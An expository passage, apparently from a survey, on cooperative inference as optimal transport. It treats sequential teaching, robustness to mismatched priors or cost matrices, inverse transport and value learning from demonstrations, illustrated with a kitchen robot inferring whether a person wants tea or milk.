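where I is the mutual information. With equal priors and ε below 1, a perfect code minimizes this, but so does the reverse code, in which the kettle means milk. With n data and n hypotheses, n! codes tie. In the earlier model M favored some codes over others, but here it does not appear in the objective and can only enter through the sets.

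If the learner's set contains only the literal learner's table and the teacher's set contains all couplings of r and c, the objective is the EOT objective of Wang and colleagues with λ = 1/ε, apart from a constant. Only the teacher then has a choice to make, so Hao and colleagues describe the earlier models as having "effectively only one agent".

They also prove that if the teacher may use any table with column sums c, the teacher's plan approaches the EOT plan as δ grows without limit. On matrix B with uniform priors and ε = 1, the teacher at δ = 0 behaves like one who reasons one step ahead of a literal learner, and a person who wants black tea fills the kettle with probability 0.750. This probability falls to 0.732 at δ = 1 and approaches 0.710, the limit of mutual reasoning, as δ increases.

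### Teaching as encoding

A *variational autoencoder* is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns an input into a compressed, partly random code, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the input from the code. If the input is a hypothesis and the code is a datum, the teacher is the encoder and the learner is the decoder. Hao and colleagues show that adding the constant H(c) to their objective turns it into

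−[sum over all d and h of P_T(d, h) · log L(h | d)] + ε · D(P_T‖r ⊗ c) + δ · D(r_T‖r)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the learner's average surprise at the intended hypothesis. The second measures how much the teacher's choices for each hypothesis differ from r. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the whole expression is the standard training loss of a variational autoencoder. Networks have the practical advantage of handling a continuous range of hypotheses.

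Hao and colleagues first checked the connection with cooperative inference, which corresponds to ε = 1 and δ = 0 with the two agents taking turns to minimize. Starting from random matrices with 5 to 80 data, their networks reached the cooperative inference plans with an average total error of at most 0.0006. When they trained both networks at once, the outcome depended heavily on the random initial weights. In tables of the same sizes with 50 starts each, different runs at ε = 1 reached different plans, as expected from the tie among couplings.

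With 20 data and 100 starts, the index rose as ε went from 0 to 1. This rise does not follow from the objective, whose minimum for every ε below 1 is a perfect code with an index of 1, so gradient descent must have stopped short of the minimum. It can get stuck when two hypotheses share a datum while another datum goes unused. If the learner would misread the unused datum, the teacher gains nothing by switching to it unless the learner changes too. Hao and colleagues suggest approximating the best pair by averaging over many starts, but below ε = 1 this can make the result worse, because the average of two opposite codes conveys no information.

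In another simulation, the teacher conveyed points in a plane using 100 data. Hao and colleagues widened the range of random starting weights from 0.01 to 0.8, which they interpret as reducing common ground. The learner's reconstructions became less accurate, and the teacher used fewer of the data. But training adjusted both networks to lower one shared loss, so neither agent had to act on a private, mistaken model of the other, which caused the problems in the previous section.

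### Priors as rough guides

Wang, Wang and Shafto (2023), in *Generalized Belief Transport*, model a single learner who has a fixed cost matrix C but may miss the totals r and c at a price. The learner finds the non-negative table P that minimizes

[sum over all d and h of C(d, h) · P(d, h)] − ε_P · H(P) + ε_r · D(row sums of P‖r) + ε_c · D(column sums of P‖c)

and normalizes the row of the observed datum to get a belief. (H and D need small correction terms here because P may not sum to one.) This is unbalanced optimal transport with a penalty on both sets of totals.

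The weight ε_P corresponds to 1/λ, so the lower it is, the greedier the learner. The weight ε_r expresses how strictly the learner holds to the expected data frequencies, and ε_c how strictly it holds to its prior over hypotheses. Several familiar learners are special cases:

| Learner | ε_P | ε_r | ε_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 0 | ∞ |
| Cooperative | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Discriminative (transport with no reward for randomness) | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |
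| Frequentist (counts data, ignores the prior) | ∞ | ∞ | 0 |

The algorithm is a partial form of Sinkhorn scaling. Full scaling multiplies each row by the factor that brings it to its target. The learner instead multiplies the row by that factor raised to the power ε_r / (ε_r + ε_P). A power of 0 leaves the row unchanged, and a power of 1 normalizes it fully. Columns work the same way, with ε_c in place of ε_r.

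With −log B as the cost, uniform priors, ε_P = 1 and ε_c = ∞, increasing ε_r takes the robot smoothly from a literal to a cooperative reading:

| ε_r | 0 | 1 | 5 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in black tea after the kettle | 0.600 | 0.647 | 0.688 | 0.710 |
| Belief in black tea after the fridge | 0.200 | 0.234 | 0.269 | 0.290 |

Wang, Wang and Shafto prove that the plan changes continuously with the weights when ε_P is positive and all three weights are finite. The plan also has a limit as weights go to infinity, except where ε_P and at least one other weight go to infinity together. The frequentist learner falls under this exception, so the plan approaches it only along a particular path. Whenever ε_c is infinite, the learner updates by Bayes's rule, with c as the prior and the likelihoods taken from the plan.

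Soft totals also remove the problem of infeasible priors. Matrix A allowed no coupling when r = (0.3, 0.7) and the wants were equally likely. With the same priors, setting ε_P = ε_r = 1 and ε_c = ∞ gives a plan of about [[0.5, 0.108], [0, 0.392]], and the robot's belief in black tea after the kettle is 0.82.

Learners in this family behave very differently from one another when they repeat the update, using each new belief as the next prior, on data from a source that does not adapt to them. A Bayesian learner almost surely becomes certain of the hypothesis whose column is closest to the true data frequencies. A learner with ε_r = ε_c = ∞ who knows those frequencies also becomes certain of one hypothesis, but Wang, Wang and Shafto prove that it ends at h with probability c(h), its initial prior. Because the plan is a coupling, the average belief in h after the next datum, which is the sum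 of r(d) · L(h | d) over all data, equals the current c(h). On average, then, the data do not shift belief toward any hypothesis.

Suppose a person always wants milk and behaves as B describes, filling the kettle 60% of the time. A Bayesian robot eventually becomes certain of milk. A robot that starts at even odds, uses r = (0.6, 0.4) and enforces both totals becomes certain of black tea in half of all runs. Wang, Wang and Shafto present this kind of learning as a strength, because the learner reshapes the winning column to match the data and can acquire a hypothesis that was not on its list. But the robot makes tea according to the column's label, which is random in this example.

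In simulations of a 5×5 problem with 400,000 data sequences per learner, the outcomes shifted gradually between these two patterns as ε_r increased. Another simulation compared learners who had to decide after seeing ten data points. A learner who used Bayesian reasoning for nine steps and then jumped to the discriminative setting assigned an average probability of 0.94 to the hypothesis it favored, compared with 0.996 for one who moved there gradually. These figures don't measure how often the learners were right.

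Soft totals did help when the source of the data changed. When data frequencies cycled every 18 steps, the average beliefs of a learner with finite, positive weights kept cycling too, while a Bayesian learner's beliefs tended to settle.

The framework only partly addresses mismatched beliefs. A learner who doubts r can lower ε_r instead of relying on a wrong value. But the learner still treats C as exact, and errors in C are the ones that can ruin a perfect code. A teacher who wants to predict such a learner also has to know three more numbers.

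### Inferring the costs behind a plan

An agent who is unsure of a partner's matrix could try to learn it by watching. *Inverse optimal transport* starts from a plan and asks which costs would make it optimal. Chiu, Wang and Shafto (2021), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inverse Optimal Transport*, show that for a positive plan P these are exactly the costs of the form

C(d, h) = −(1/λ) · log P(d, h) + a(d) + b(h)

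where a and b are any row and column terms that keep the costs non-negative. Such terms only rescale the rows and columns of exp(−λC), so the plan fixes the cross ratios of that matrix and nothing else about it. In their example, the observed table is [[1, 2, 3], [2, 3, 1]]. It has three cross ratios, 3/4, 2/9 and 1/6, but the last is the product of the other two. Two equations for six costs leave a four-dimensional set of solutions. In general, n + m − 1 dimensions remain.

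The greediness λ is also unknown. A cross ratio of 6 in the plan could come from a matrix with a cross ratio of 6 and λ = 1, or from one with a cross ratio of 2.45 and λ = 2. An observer therefore cannot tell whether the costs differ a lot or the person acts decisively on smaller differences.

Chiu and colleagues handle the ambiguity with a prior P₀ over costs instead of picking one solution. If the observer sees the plan without error, Bayes's rule gives

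P(C | P) ∝ P₀(C) if C produces the plan P, and 0 otherwise

Watching more of the same plan cannot distinguish between the matrices in the solution set, so their relative probabilities come entirely from the prior. Suppose the observer has found a cross ratio of 6 in the kitchen and assumes that each column of the matrix sums to one, so that one column determines the other. If the literal probability that people who want black tea fill the kettle is 0.9, or odds of 9, the odds for milk must be 9/6, a probability of 0.6, and the matrix is B. If the first probability is 0.5 instead, the second is 1/7.

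Chiu and colleagues sample from the posterior by repeatedly multiplying the rows and columns of the current matrix by random factors, which keeps it in the solution set, and accepting or rejecting each move according to the prior. Noise in the plan widens this set. A bounded error in one entry turns it into a band of parallel sets, and a Gaussian error adds a dimension, though costs that fit the observed value remain the most probable.

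They compared the sampler with a 2020 algorithm by Ma and colleagues that forces the costs to be symmetric. When the true costs were symmetric, both methods had relative errors below 0.00001. When small random changes broke the symmetry, the sampler's errors were between 0.0001 and 0.001, about a tenth of the older algorithm's.

Chiu and colleagues also studied migration between nine European countries. After adding 4% noise to one entry, they predicted its true value to within 1% in all three cases they report. This accuracy is weak evidence about the costs, because every cost in the solution set reproduces the plan it came from. When they removed the entry instead, their predictions were much less accurate. They predicted 3,699 migrants in one case, where the true number was 452, and 12,349 in another, where it was 16,560.

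The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions about a partner who reasons until convergence, because every matrix in the solution set leads to the same plan, even after the priors change. It does matter if the partner stops reasoning early or if the observer wants to recover the costs themselves.

Of the three models, inverse transport comes closest to addressing the concern about mismatched matrices, but it needs a record of which hypothesis went with which datum. A robot trying to learn what people want has no such record unless they tell it afterwards what they wanted. The observer must also be right that the person's behavior came from EOT.

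### Later work on recovering costs

Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly extended the inverse problem. In *Learning Universal Costs via Multi-Observation Inverse Optimal Transport*, Bao, Li and Sun (2026) infer one cost matrix from several plans with different totals. With 20 noisy plans, their relative error was 0.012, compared with 0.147 from a single plan and 0.022 from averaging 20 separate estimates. More plans reduce the error from noise but not the basic ambiguity, because the solution sets of different plans are parallel. One cost can fit all the plans exactly only if the plans are rescalings of each other, and then they all have the same solution set.

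Stronger assumptions about the costs can narrow the set. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sinkhorn Linearization and the Spectral Proxy*, write the cost as a weighted sum of known features, so the list of features becomes the shared assumption. For a K×K table, they show that an observer can recover at most (K − 1)² weights, the number of independent cross ratios, and only relative to the strength of the entropy term. In the 2×2 kitchen example, that means at most one weight.

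Peyré, Poon and Tron (2026), in *Second-order geometry of optimal transport*, consider plans without the entropy term. For continuous points x and y and costs of the form −xᵀAy, a single smooth plan can determine the matrix A up to a positive factor. This requires the second derivatives of the function that generates the plan to vary enough to span all symmetric matrices. In two or more dimensions, a plan between finitely many points or between Gaussian distributions may not determine A even up to a positive factor, so the result does not extend to finite tables of data and hypotheses.

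In *Learning from samples*, Andrade, Peyré and Poon (2025) combine inverse and unbalanced transport and prove that the inferred costs are stable if the features describing them meet a certain condition. With soft totals, the expense of a datum affects the plan, which can help an observer infer that expense. An observer in the kitchen who knew B, r and the weight of the penalty could work out the expense of going to the fridge from how often the person fills the kettle.

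## Teaching over many rounds: sequential cooperative Bayesian inference

A single datum often leaves the learner unsure, but the teacher can usually offer another. On matrix B, mutual reasoning about one datum brought the cooperative index only to 0.588. In *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020), Junqi Wang, Pei Wang and Patrick Shafto study a teacher who keeps offering data to teach the same hypothesis. In their model, *sequential cooperative Bayesian inference* (SCBI), each round is one complete exchange as described above, with the learner's latest belief replacing the prior c.

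### The algorithm

Let θ be the learner's current belief over the hypotheses, n the number of data and h the true hypothesis. The prior over data is uniform. In each round:

1. Both agents scale M until every row sums to 1/n and the columns sum to θ.
2. The teacher divides the column for h by θ(h) and draws a datum with the resulting probabilities.
3. The learner takes the row for that datum and multiplies it by n. This is the new θ.
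4. The teacher makes the same update, so that both agents enter the next round with the same θ.

Both agents know the starting belief and see every datum, so the teacher can compute the learner's current belief without asking the learner anything.

Wang, Wang and Shafto assume here that M has no zeros and that there are at least as many data as hypotheses. They also assume that no two columns of M are proportional, since otherwise no datum could distinguish those two hypotheses. They assume that the teacher's matrix is a rescaling of the learner's and that the teacher knows the learner's initial prior, but they relax these two assumptions when they study robustness.

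### Two rounds in the untidy kitchen

Suppose the robot starts at even odds and uses matrix B, in which d1 is filling the kettle and d2 is going to the fridge. The first round is the exchange from the earlier sections, so a filled kettle raises the robot's belief in black tea to 0.710. In the second round the agents scale B again, this time to column sums of 0.710 and 0.290. The table gives the belief in black tea after each possible sequence, both for the robot and for an ordinary Bayesian learner who treats the columns of B as fixed likelihoods.

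| Data so far | Cooperative learner | Ordinary Bayesian learner |
|---|---|---|
| d1 | 0.710 | 0.600 |
| d2 | 0.290 | 0.200 |
| d1, d1 | 0.877 | 0.692 |
| d1, d2 | 0.543 | 0.273 |
| d2, d1 | 0.457 | 0.273 |
| d2, d2 | 0.123 | 0.059 |

The order of observations affects only the cooperative learner's beliefs. For the ordinary learner, each filled kettle multiplies the odds of black tea by 1.5 and each trip to the fridge multiplies them by 1/4, so their order doesn't change the result. The cooperative learner's factors depend on what it already believes. A trip to the fridge multiplies the odds by 0.408 if it comes first but by 0.485 if it follows a filled kettle.

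The prior over data causes the difference. After the first filled kettle, black tea accounts for 71% of the occasions in the agents' shared tally, but the prior still requires half of all occasions to be trips to the fridge. More of those trips must then come from people who want black tea. The robot now expects such a person to go to the fridge 38% of the time instead of 29%, so a trip there counts less against black tea. Early data therefore carry more weight than late data, and a learner who works from a record of someone's moves needs to know the order of the moves as well as how many there were of each kind.

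If the person always wants black tea, the robot's average belief in black tea rises from 0.5 to 0.588 after one round and 0.644 after two. For an ordinary learner who sees moves drawn from the black tea column of B, the averages are 0.560 and 0.610.

### Why the learner reaches the truth

Wang, Wang and Shafto prove that SCBI is *consistent*, meaning that the learner's belief in the true hypothesis converges to 1 if the shared prior gives that hypothesis nonzero probability.

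Consider the beliefs in h that the learner could hold after the next datum, L(h | d) for each d. Since all data have the same prior, the plain average of these beliefs is the current one, θ(h). But the teacher shows each datum in proportion to L(h | d), which favors the higher values. The average under teaching works out as

expected new θ(h) = θ(h) + V / θ(h)

where V is the variance of L(h | d) across the data. In the first round on B the two possible beliefs are 0.710 and 0.290, V is 0.044, and the expected belief rises by 0.088. The right-hand side is never below θ(h). A bounded quantity that never falls in expectation, whatever its history, must converge, by a standard theorem about random processes called the martingale convergence theorem.

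It remains to show that the belief cannot converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1. A single round can bring no gain. For example, with equal beliefs and the columns (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), the learner's belief in the first hypothesis stays at 1/3 whatever the teacher shows. But the beliefs in the other two change, so later rounds no longer start from equal beliefs.

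To rule out a permanent stall, look at the odds of each rival h′ against h. When h is true and the learner uses Bayes's rule with the teacher's actual probabilities, these odds neither rise nor fall on average. They are never negative, so they too must settle, and at a finite value. The learner's belief in h therefore cannot sink to zero. If a rival kept some belief in the limit, no datum that the teacher still shows could go on shifting the odds between h and h′. The teacher shows every datum with positive probability, so T(d | h) and T(d | h′) would have to be equal for all data. That would make two columns of the scaled matrix proportional, and therefore two columns of M, which the second assumption excludes. (The first assumption plays no part in this argument.)

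### How fast each learner converges

An ordinary Bayesian learner also reaches the truth given enough independent data from the column of h, so consistency is no reason to prefer cooperation. The relevant comparison is speed, which is naturally measured by how much the log odds of the truth, log[θ(h) / (1 − θ(h))], grow per round in the long run. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

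If the columns of M sum to one, each datum d adds log[M(d, h) / M(d, h′)] to the ordinary learner's log odds of h against h′. When the data are drawn from the column of h, the average increase is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of that column from the column of h′. The learner's rate of convergence is the smallest of these divergences over all h′ ≠ h, because the hypothesis with the smallest divergence takes the longest to rule out.

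The cooperative rate depends on what the teacher does once the learner is nearly convinced of h. Almost all the probability in the agents' joint table is then in the column for h, but each row must still sum to 1/n, so that column must be almost uniform. The teacher therefore picks each data point with nearly equal probability, regardless of M. On B, a person who wants black tea fills the kettle with probability 0.710 at first, 0.618 after one filled kettle and 0.547 after two, approaching 1/2.

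Such data still inform the learner, because the column for a rival does not become uniform. The row factors that flatten the column for h are proportional to 1/M(d, h), and they turn the column for h′ into one proportional to the likelihood ratio

x(d) = M(d, h′) / M(d, h)

If black tea is nearly certain on B, the robot expects someone who wants milk to fill the kettle only one time in seven. Each filled kettle then multiplies the odds of black tea by 3.5, and each trip to the fridge multiplies them by 0.583. Since the person does both equally often, the average gain in log odds is positive. For any matrix it is

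log(mean of x(d)) − mean of log x(d)

with both means taken evenly over the data. The rate is again the smallest value over all rivals. It is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, and it is zero only if x(d) is the same for every datum.

On B, with black tea as the truth, x is (2/3, 4). The log of its mean is 0.847 and the mean of its log is 0.490, so the cooperative rate is 0.357 nats per round, compared with 0.226 for ordinary learning. At these rates, the odds increase a hundredfold in about 13 rounds of cooperation and about 20 of ordinary learning.

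For two data and two hypotheses, the cooperative rate simplifies to log[(√ρ + 1/√ρ) / 2], where ρ is the cross ratio. It is therefore the same whichever hypothesis is true, while the ordinary rate usually is not:

| Column of the truth | Column of the rival | Cooperative rate | Ordinary rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.357 | 0.226 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.357 | 0.311 |
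| (0.4, 0.6) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.680 | 0.751 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.680 | 0.551 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.754 | 0.832 |
| (0.01, 0.99) | (0.02, 0.98) | 0.061 | 0.003 |

Cooperation slows learning in two of these cases. In the third row, the second datum is six times as likely under the true hypothesis as under the other. Someone who samples from the true hypothesis's column shows it 60% of the time, but the cooperative teacher ends up showing it only half the time. In the fifth row, each hypothesis strongly favors its own datum, and showing the data more evenly slows learning whichever hypothesis is true. Cooperation helps most in the last row, where the two hypotheses differ mainly in how often they produce a rare datum. The cooperative teacher shows that datum about half the time instead of once in a hundred.

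If the algorithm allows any prior over data r, the plain means in the cooperative rate become means weighted by r. When r equals the column of the true hypothesis, the mean of x(d) is one, so its logarithm is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary rate. The two learners therefore differ in the long run only in the frequencies of their data. A uniform r is a convention rather than an optimum. For black tea on B, r = (0.64, 0.36) would raise the rate to 0.385, but it would lower the rate for milk to 0.287, below the ordinary learner's 0.311.

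### How general the advantage is

Counterexamples show that cooperation is not always faster, so Wang, Wang and Shafto compared the two rates on randomly generated matrices of different sizes. The cooperative rate was usually higher, but this is an empirical result that depends on the distribution used to generate the matrices.

With two hypotheses, the average rates can be computed directly. If each column is drawn uniformly from all probability distributions over n data, the ordinary rate averages (n − 1)/n. For n = 2, the cooperative rate averages π²/8 − log 2, or about 0.541, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary rate, and it is higher for about two thirds of the matrices. The gap widens as n grows, and at n = 10 the cooperative average is about 1.27 and the ordinary average is 0.90. The cooperative average grows without limit, though extremely slowly, while the ordinary average always stays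 below 1. With three or more hypotheses, each rate is a minimum over several rival hypotheses, and the evidence for cooperation's advantage comes from the simulations.

These comparisons also use data that nobody chose. A person could instead repeat the most informative move to a robot that takes every move literally. On B, this raises the log odds by 0.405 per round for black tea and 1.386 for milk, both faster than SCBI. The robot would identify the right drink sooner, even though it would be wrong about how the person picks moves.

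The long-run rates need not hold in early rounds. In later work on generalized belief transport, Wang and colleagues simulated nine learners ranging from Bayesian to cooperative. After the first few rounds, the log odds of the hypothesis each learner was settling on grew almost linearly, as a constant rate implies.

### A teacher who is wrong about the learner's prior

The teacher's habit of evening out the data is harmless when the learner is convinced, but it causes trouble when the teacher wrongly believes the learner is convinced. Wang and colleagues showed that in a single exchange, a small enough disagreement changes the plans only slightly. Over many rounds, however, a wrong prior can have a permanent effect.

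Suppose the person wants black tea and believes the robot is already sure of it, while the robot still considers both drinks equally likely. The person fills the kettle and goes to the fridge about equally often. The robot reads each move as a deliberate signal, and its belief drifts until it eventually becomes certain of one of the drinks. If it becomes certain of milk, nothing afterwards looks odd to either of them, because a robot convinced of milk also expects to see both moves equally often.

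It is possible to work out how often this happens. Write t for the belief in h that the teacher attributes to the learner. In each round the teacher shows a datum with probability

(t after the datum) / (n · t before it)

When these are multiplied over k rounds, every intermediate value of t cancels, and a whole sequence of data has probability

(1/nᵏ) · (final t / initial t)

The factor 1/nᵏ is the probability of drawing the sequence uniformly at random. In the long run, t approaches either 0 or 1. Teaching h therefore amounts to drawing data at random and keeping only the sequences that would convince a learner who started from the prior the teacher assumes.

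The real learner starts from a different prior, l. On random data, the cooperative learner becomes certain of h with probability l, by the theorem of Wang and colleagues on learners who enforce both totals. With two hypotheses, a learner who starts with more belief in h also stays ahead of one who starts with less, as long as both see the same data. So if l is below t, every sequence that convinces the real learner would also convince the imagined one, and the learner ends up at the truth with probability

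l / t

If l is at least t, the learner always ends up at the truth.

Suppose the person always wants black tea and assumes the robot starts at even odds. If the robot's prior for black tea is actually 0.4, it becomes certain of milk in one run out of five, and if the prior is 0.25, it does so in half of all runs. A person who thinks the robot is 99% sure of black tea when it is at even odds does hardly better than chance. Underestimating the robot's prior for black tea does no harm in the long run. A teacher who is unsure what the learner knows should therefore err on the side of assuming too little.

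An ordinary Bayesian learner doesn't have this weakness, because its data don't depend on a guess about the learner. If the data come independently from the column of the true hypothesis, it reaches the truth from any prior that gives every hypothesis some probability. A bad prior only delays it. For example, a robot that starts with a belief of 0.01 in black tea needs about 20 extra rounds on B to reach even odds.

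A misled learner can also reach certainty quickly. For two data and two hypotheses, the robot's log odds grow at the same rate of log[(√ρ + 1/√ρ) / 2] whether it is settling on the right drink or the wrong one. Wang and colleagues ran a larger test with data from a source that ignores the learner. They drew 100 random problems of each size and simulated 1,000 sequences of up to 10,000 data for each. A run counted as settled once the belief in some hypothesis passed 0.999, whether or not that hypothesis was right. With ten possible data and ten hypotheses, about half the runs had settled after ten observations when the learner held both totals nearly fixed and estimated r from what it had seen. Learners that estimated r settled sooner than learners that knew the true frequencies.

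### The conjectured bound

Wang, Wang and Shafto call the long-run average of the learner's belief in the truth the success rate. From simulations with perturbed priors they conjecture that it is at least

1 − ε / θ(h)

where θ(h) is the teacher's prior on the truth and ε is the distance between the two agents' priors. The bound becomes weaker as the teacher's prior on the truth gets smaller, so the same disagreement could do more harm to a hypothesis that both agents find improbable.

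The argument above proves the conjecture for two hypotheses. If l is less than the teacher's prior t = θ(h) by ε, then l/t is exactly 1 − ε/t, and no better bound of this form is possible.

For three or more hypotheses, the bound appears to be unproved. The ordering that simplified the two-hypothesis case no longer works, because two learners can agree about h and disagree about the other hypotheses. The 2023 work by Wang and colleagues proves the theorem about random data but does not revisit this conjecture. Its own conjectures concern whether other kinds of learner become certain of anything.

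For any number of hypotheses, the success rate approaches 1 as the two priors approach each other. After enough rounds, nearly every sequence has brought the imagined learner close to certainty, and if the priors are close enough, the real learner's beliefs over that fixed number of rounds are nearly the same. This result is weaker than the conjecture, which also specifies how much the success rate falls for each unit of difference between the priors.

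### A learner with a different matrix

Disagreement about M has a similar effect. The teacher selects sequences that would convince an imagined learner with the teacher's own matrix, but the real learner uses a different one. The success rate depends on how much those sequences overlap with the ones that convince the real learner. The two sets overlap completely if the matrices are rescalings of each other, as the third assumption guarantees. If the robot's cross ratio is 1/6 instead of 6 and both learners start at even odds, the sets don't overlap at all. The probability the robot gives to black tea is then always one minus the probability the person thinks it gives, so the robot ends up certain of the wrong drink every time.

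Between these extremes, any difference in cross ratio leaves some chance of failure. Suppose the person's matrix has a cross ratio of 6 and the robot's has 4. When black tea is almost certain, one filled kettle offsets about 2.3 trips to the fridge in the person's calculation but only about 1.9 in the robot's. After a long run of filled kettles and a little over twice as many trips to the fridge, the person thinks the robot favors black tea when it actually favors milk. From there the two can settle on opposite answers. But such lopsided sequences are rare, and the chance of failure goes to zero as the cross ratios approach each other.

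Wang, Wang and Shafto tested the effect of such errors by perturbing the matrix on one side only. In their simulations, small perturbations lowered the success rate a little and larger ones lowered it more. They interpret these results as support for the robustness of cooperation.

The ordinary learner settles on whichever column of its matrix is closest to the true data frequencies, so an error in the matrix either leaves the final answer unchanged or makes it completely wrong. If a person who wants black tea fills the kettle nine times in ten, and the robot has the right column for milk, the robot still learns the right drink as long as its entry for filling the kettle given black tea is between just above 0.6 and about 0.995. Errors within this range change only how fast it learns. By this standard, the ordinary learner is more robust than the cooperative learner, which has some chance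 of failing whenever the cross ratios differ.

### Letting the learner report back

In SCBI, the teacher computes the learner's belief but never checks it, so the teacher cannot detect that it has the wrong prior for the learner. A truthful report of the learner's belief would be enough to correct the error. Once the teacher's θ equals the learner's, the consistency theorem applies from that point on, unless the learner has already ruled out the true hypothesis.

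*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) provides evidence about such reports from a test of a related model with human teachers. In that model, a robot learns how a person weighs the features of an arrangement, such as where the cup stands on a table. The teacher shows it pairs of arrangements, one better than the other, and each pair rules out some of the weightings the robot still considers possible. When several people take turns teaching, each misses what the others have taught, so what a teacher thinks the robot believes differs from what it actually believes. Mirenzi and Admoni call this gap *teacher-model drift*.

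In an idealized version without noise, drift is the divergence, in bits, of the robot's belief from the teacher's picture of it. A pair that halves the robot's possibilities while the teacher is absent adds exactly one bit of drift. A statement from the robot that halves the possibilities in the teacher's picture, without excluding any the robot still considers possible, removes exactly one bit. A pair can deliver fewer bits than the teacher expects, but the shortfall never exceeds the drift. Teaching something twice reduces drift by the number of bits wasted, so an out-of-date teacher partly catches up without help.

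Drift therefore slows learning in this model but does not lead the learner to a false conclusion. The robot treats each pair as a true statement about what the person prefers, without considering why the teacher chose it. The SCBI learner can draw a false conclusion from an out-of-date teacher because it also considers the reasons for the teacher's choices.

The time lost can be considerable. In simulations where four teachers took turns of two rounds each, the number of rounds needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy grew in proportion to the number of features. Teachers with perfect knowledge of the learner needed about 0.8 rounds per feature, and teachers with no reports needed about 1.1. A robot that chose its own questions without a teacher needed about 1.6. Mirenzi and Admoni also let the robot make one statement at the start of each turn. When it chose the statement that would correct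 most of the teacher's error, teachers needed about 0.95 rounds per feature. When it summarized its average belief instead, the statements helped with 10 features but not with 20 or more.

In one study, 101 participants took turns with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they could not see. The robot's final beliefs were closer to the truth when it made the corrective statements than when it made none (an effect of 0.30 standard deviations) or only summarized its belief (0.24). The corrective statements also improved participants' results in their own rounds compared with no statements, but not significantly compared with summaries. To choose its statements, the robot had to assume that people revise their picture of it the same way it revises its own beliefs.

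## What the results guarantee for learning values from demonstrations

In value learning, each hypothesis is a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to everything that might happen. Each datum is an action or a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions. The teacher is a person who knows what they want, and the learner is a machine that has to infer it. The standard method, *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), stops at the literal stage because it assumes that the person pursues the reward as well as they can without considering the learner.

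### A game with one reward and two players

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) replace this passive watching with a game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. They prove that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's current belief about the reward.

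"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also shows that expert behavior is not always the best way to teach a robot. In its example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose the robot starts out considering all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the true value is 0.51. An expert would make two paperclips. A robot that expects an expert would infer only that θ is above 1/2 and would make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are worth the same and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each gives a higher combined value for every θ between about 0.446 and 0.554.

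*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) solves such games for people who make mistakes. The person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the team's expected reward and β measures how reliably the person chooses well, so better actions are more likely but not certain. In simulated cooking with four possible recipes and β = 5, the pair made the right dish 97% of the time. When the robot used ordinary IRL and the person ignored what it might infer, the rate was 46%. At β = 1, both pairs did badly (29% and 24%). The simulated people behaved exactly as the robot's model assumed, so these figures show what the method can achieve when that model is right.

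Some actions in these solutions serve only as signals. A person who wants soup may signal this by waiting for a turn, because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports the same behavior in larger cooking games, where waiting would be a mistake for a person working alone.

### A noisily rational demonstrator

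The transport theory covers a simpler case, in which the value of each action is fixed in advance. Let Q(a; h) be the reward a person can expect under reward function h if they start with action a. A noisily rational person then chooses a with probability

M(a, h) = exp(β · Q(a; h)) / Z(h)

where Z(h) is the sum of exp(β · Q(a′; h)) over all actions a′. With this matrix, the transport cost is

−log M(a, h) = −β · Q(a; h) + log Z(h)

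The last term depends only on the column, so it doesn't affect the best plan. Cooperative inference with a noisily rational demonstrator is therefore EOT with cost −Q and greediness λ = β.

The cross ratio for two actions and two rewards is

exp(β · [Q(a; h) + Q(a′; h′) − Q(a; h′) − Q(a′; h)])

The important quantity is how much the advantage of one action over the other changes with the reward. On matrix B with β = 1, the advantage of filling the kettle over going to the fridge is log 9 ≈ 2.20 for someone who wants black tea and log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 for someone who wants milk. The difference, 1.79, is the logarithm of the cross ratio, 6.

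If the agents also reason with a greediness λ, the entries become exp(λβQ), and their behavior depends only on the product λβ. As with inverse transport, a robot can't tell from the plan whether a person has strong preferences or chooses carefully. This is harmless when the robot serves one person, because doubling a reward function doesn't change which action is best. But the robot has no common scale for weighing one person's wishes against another's.

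Exponentials are always positive, so all the theorems about positive matrices apply, including those on convergence and smoothness. The theorems also imply that a single demonstration by a fallible person always leaves some doubt about what that person wants.

When the data are trajectories, the derivation depends on how the person chooses them. If the person picks a whole trajectory with probability proportional to exp(β · total reward), the normalizing term again depends only on the reward function and cancels. But if the person chooses each action separately using the optimal Q-values, each state in the trajectory contributes its own normalizing term. These terms depend on both the trajectory and the reward, so in general they don't cancel. Scaling still converges, but the cost in the transport problem is no longer minus the total reward.

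The derivation also doesn't cover the equilibrium that Fisac and colleagues use. Wang and colleagues treat it as a single step of scaling, but Fisac and colleagues solve for a fixed point in which Q depends on how the robot will interpret the action. No fixed cost matrix determines the outcome, so a crossed code, like the reverse convention in the tea example, can also be a solution.

### Teaching a goal on a grid

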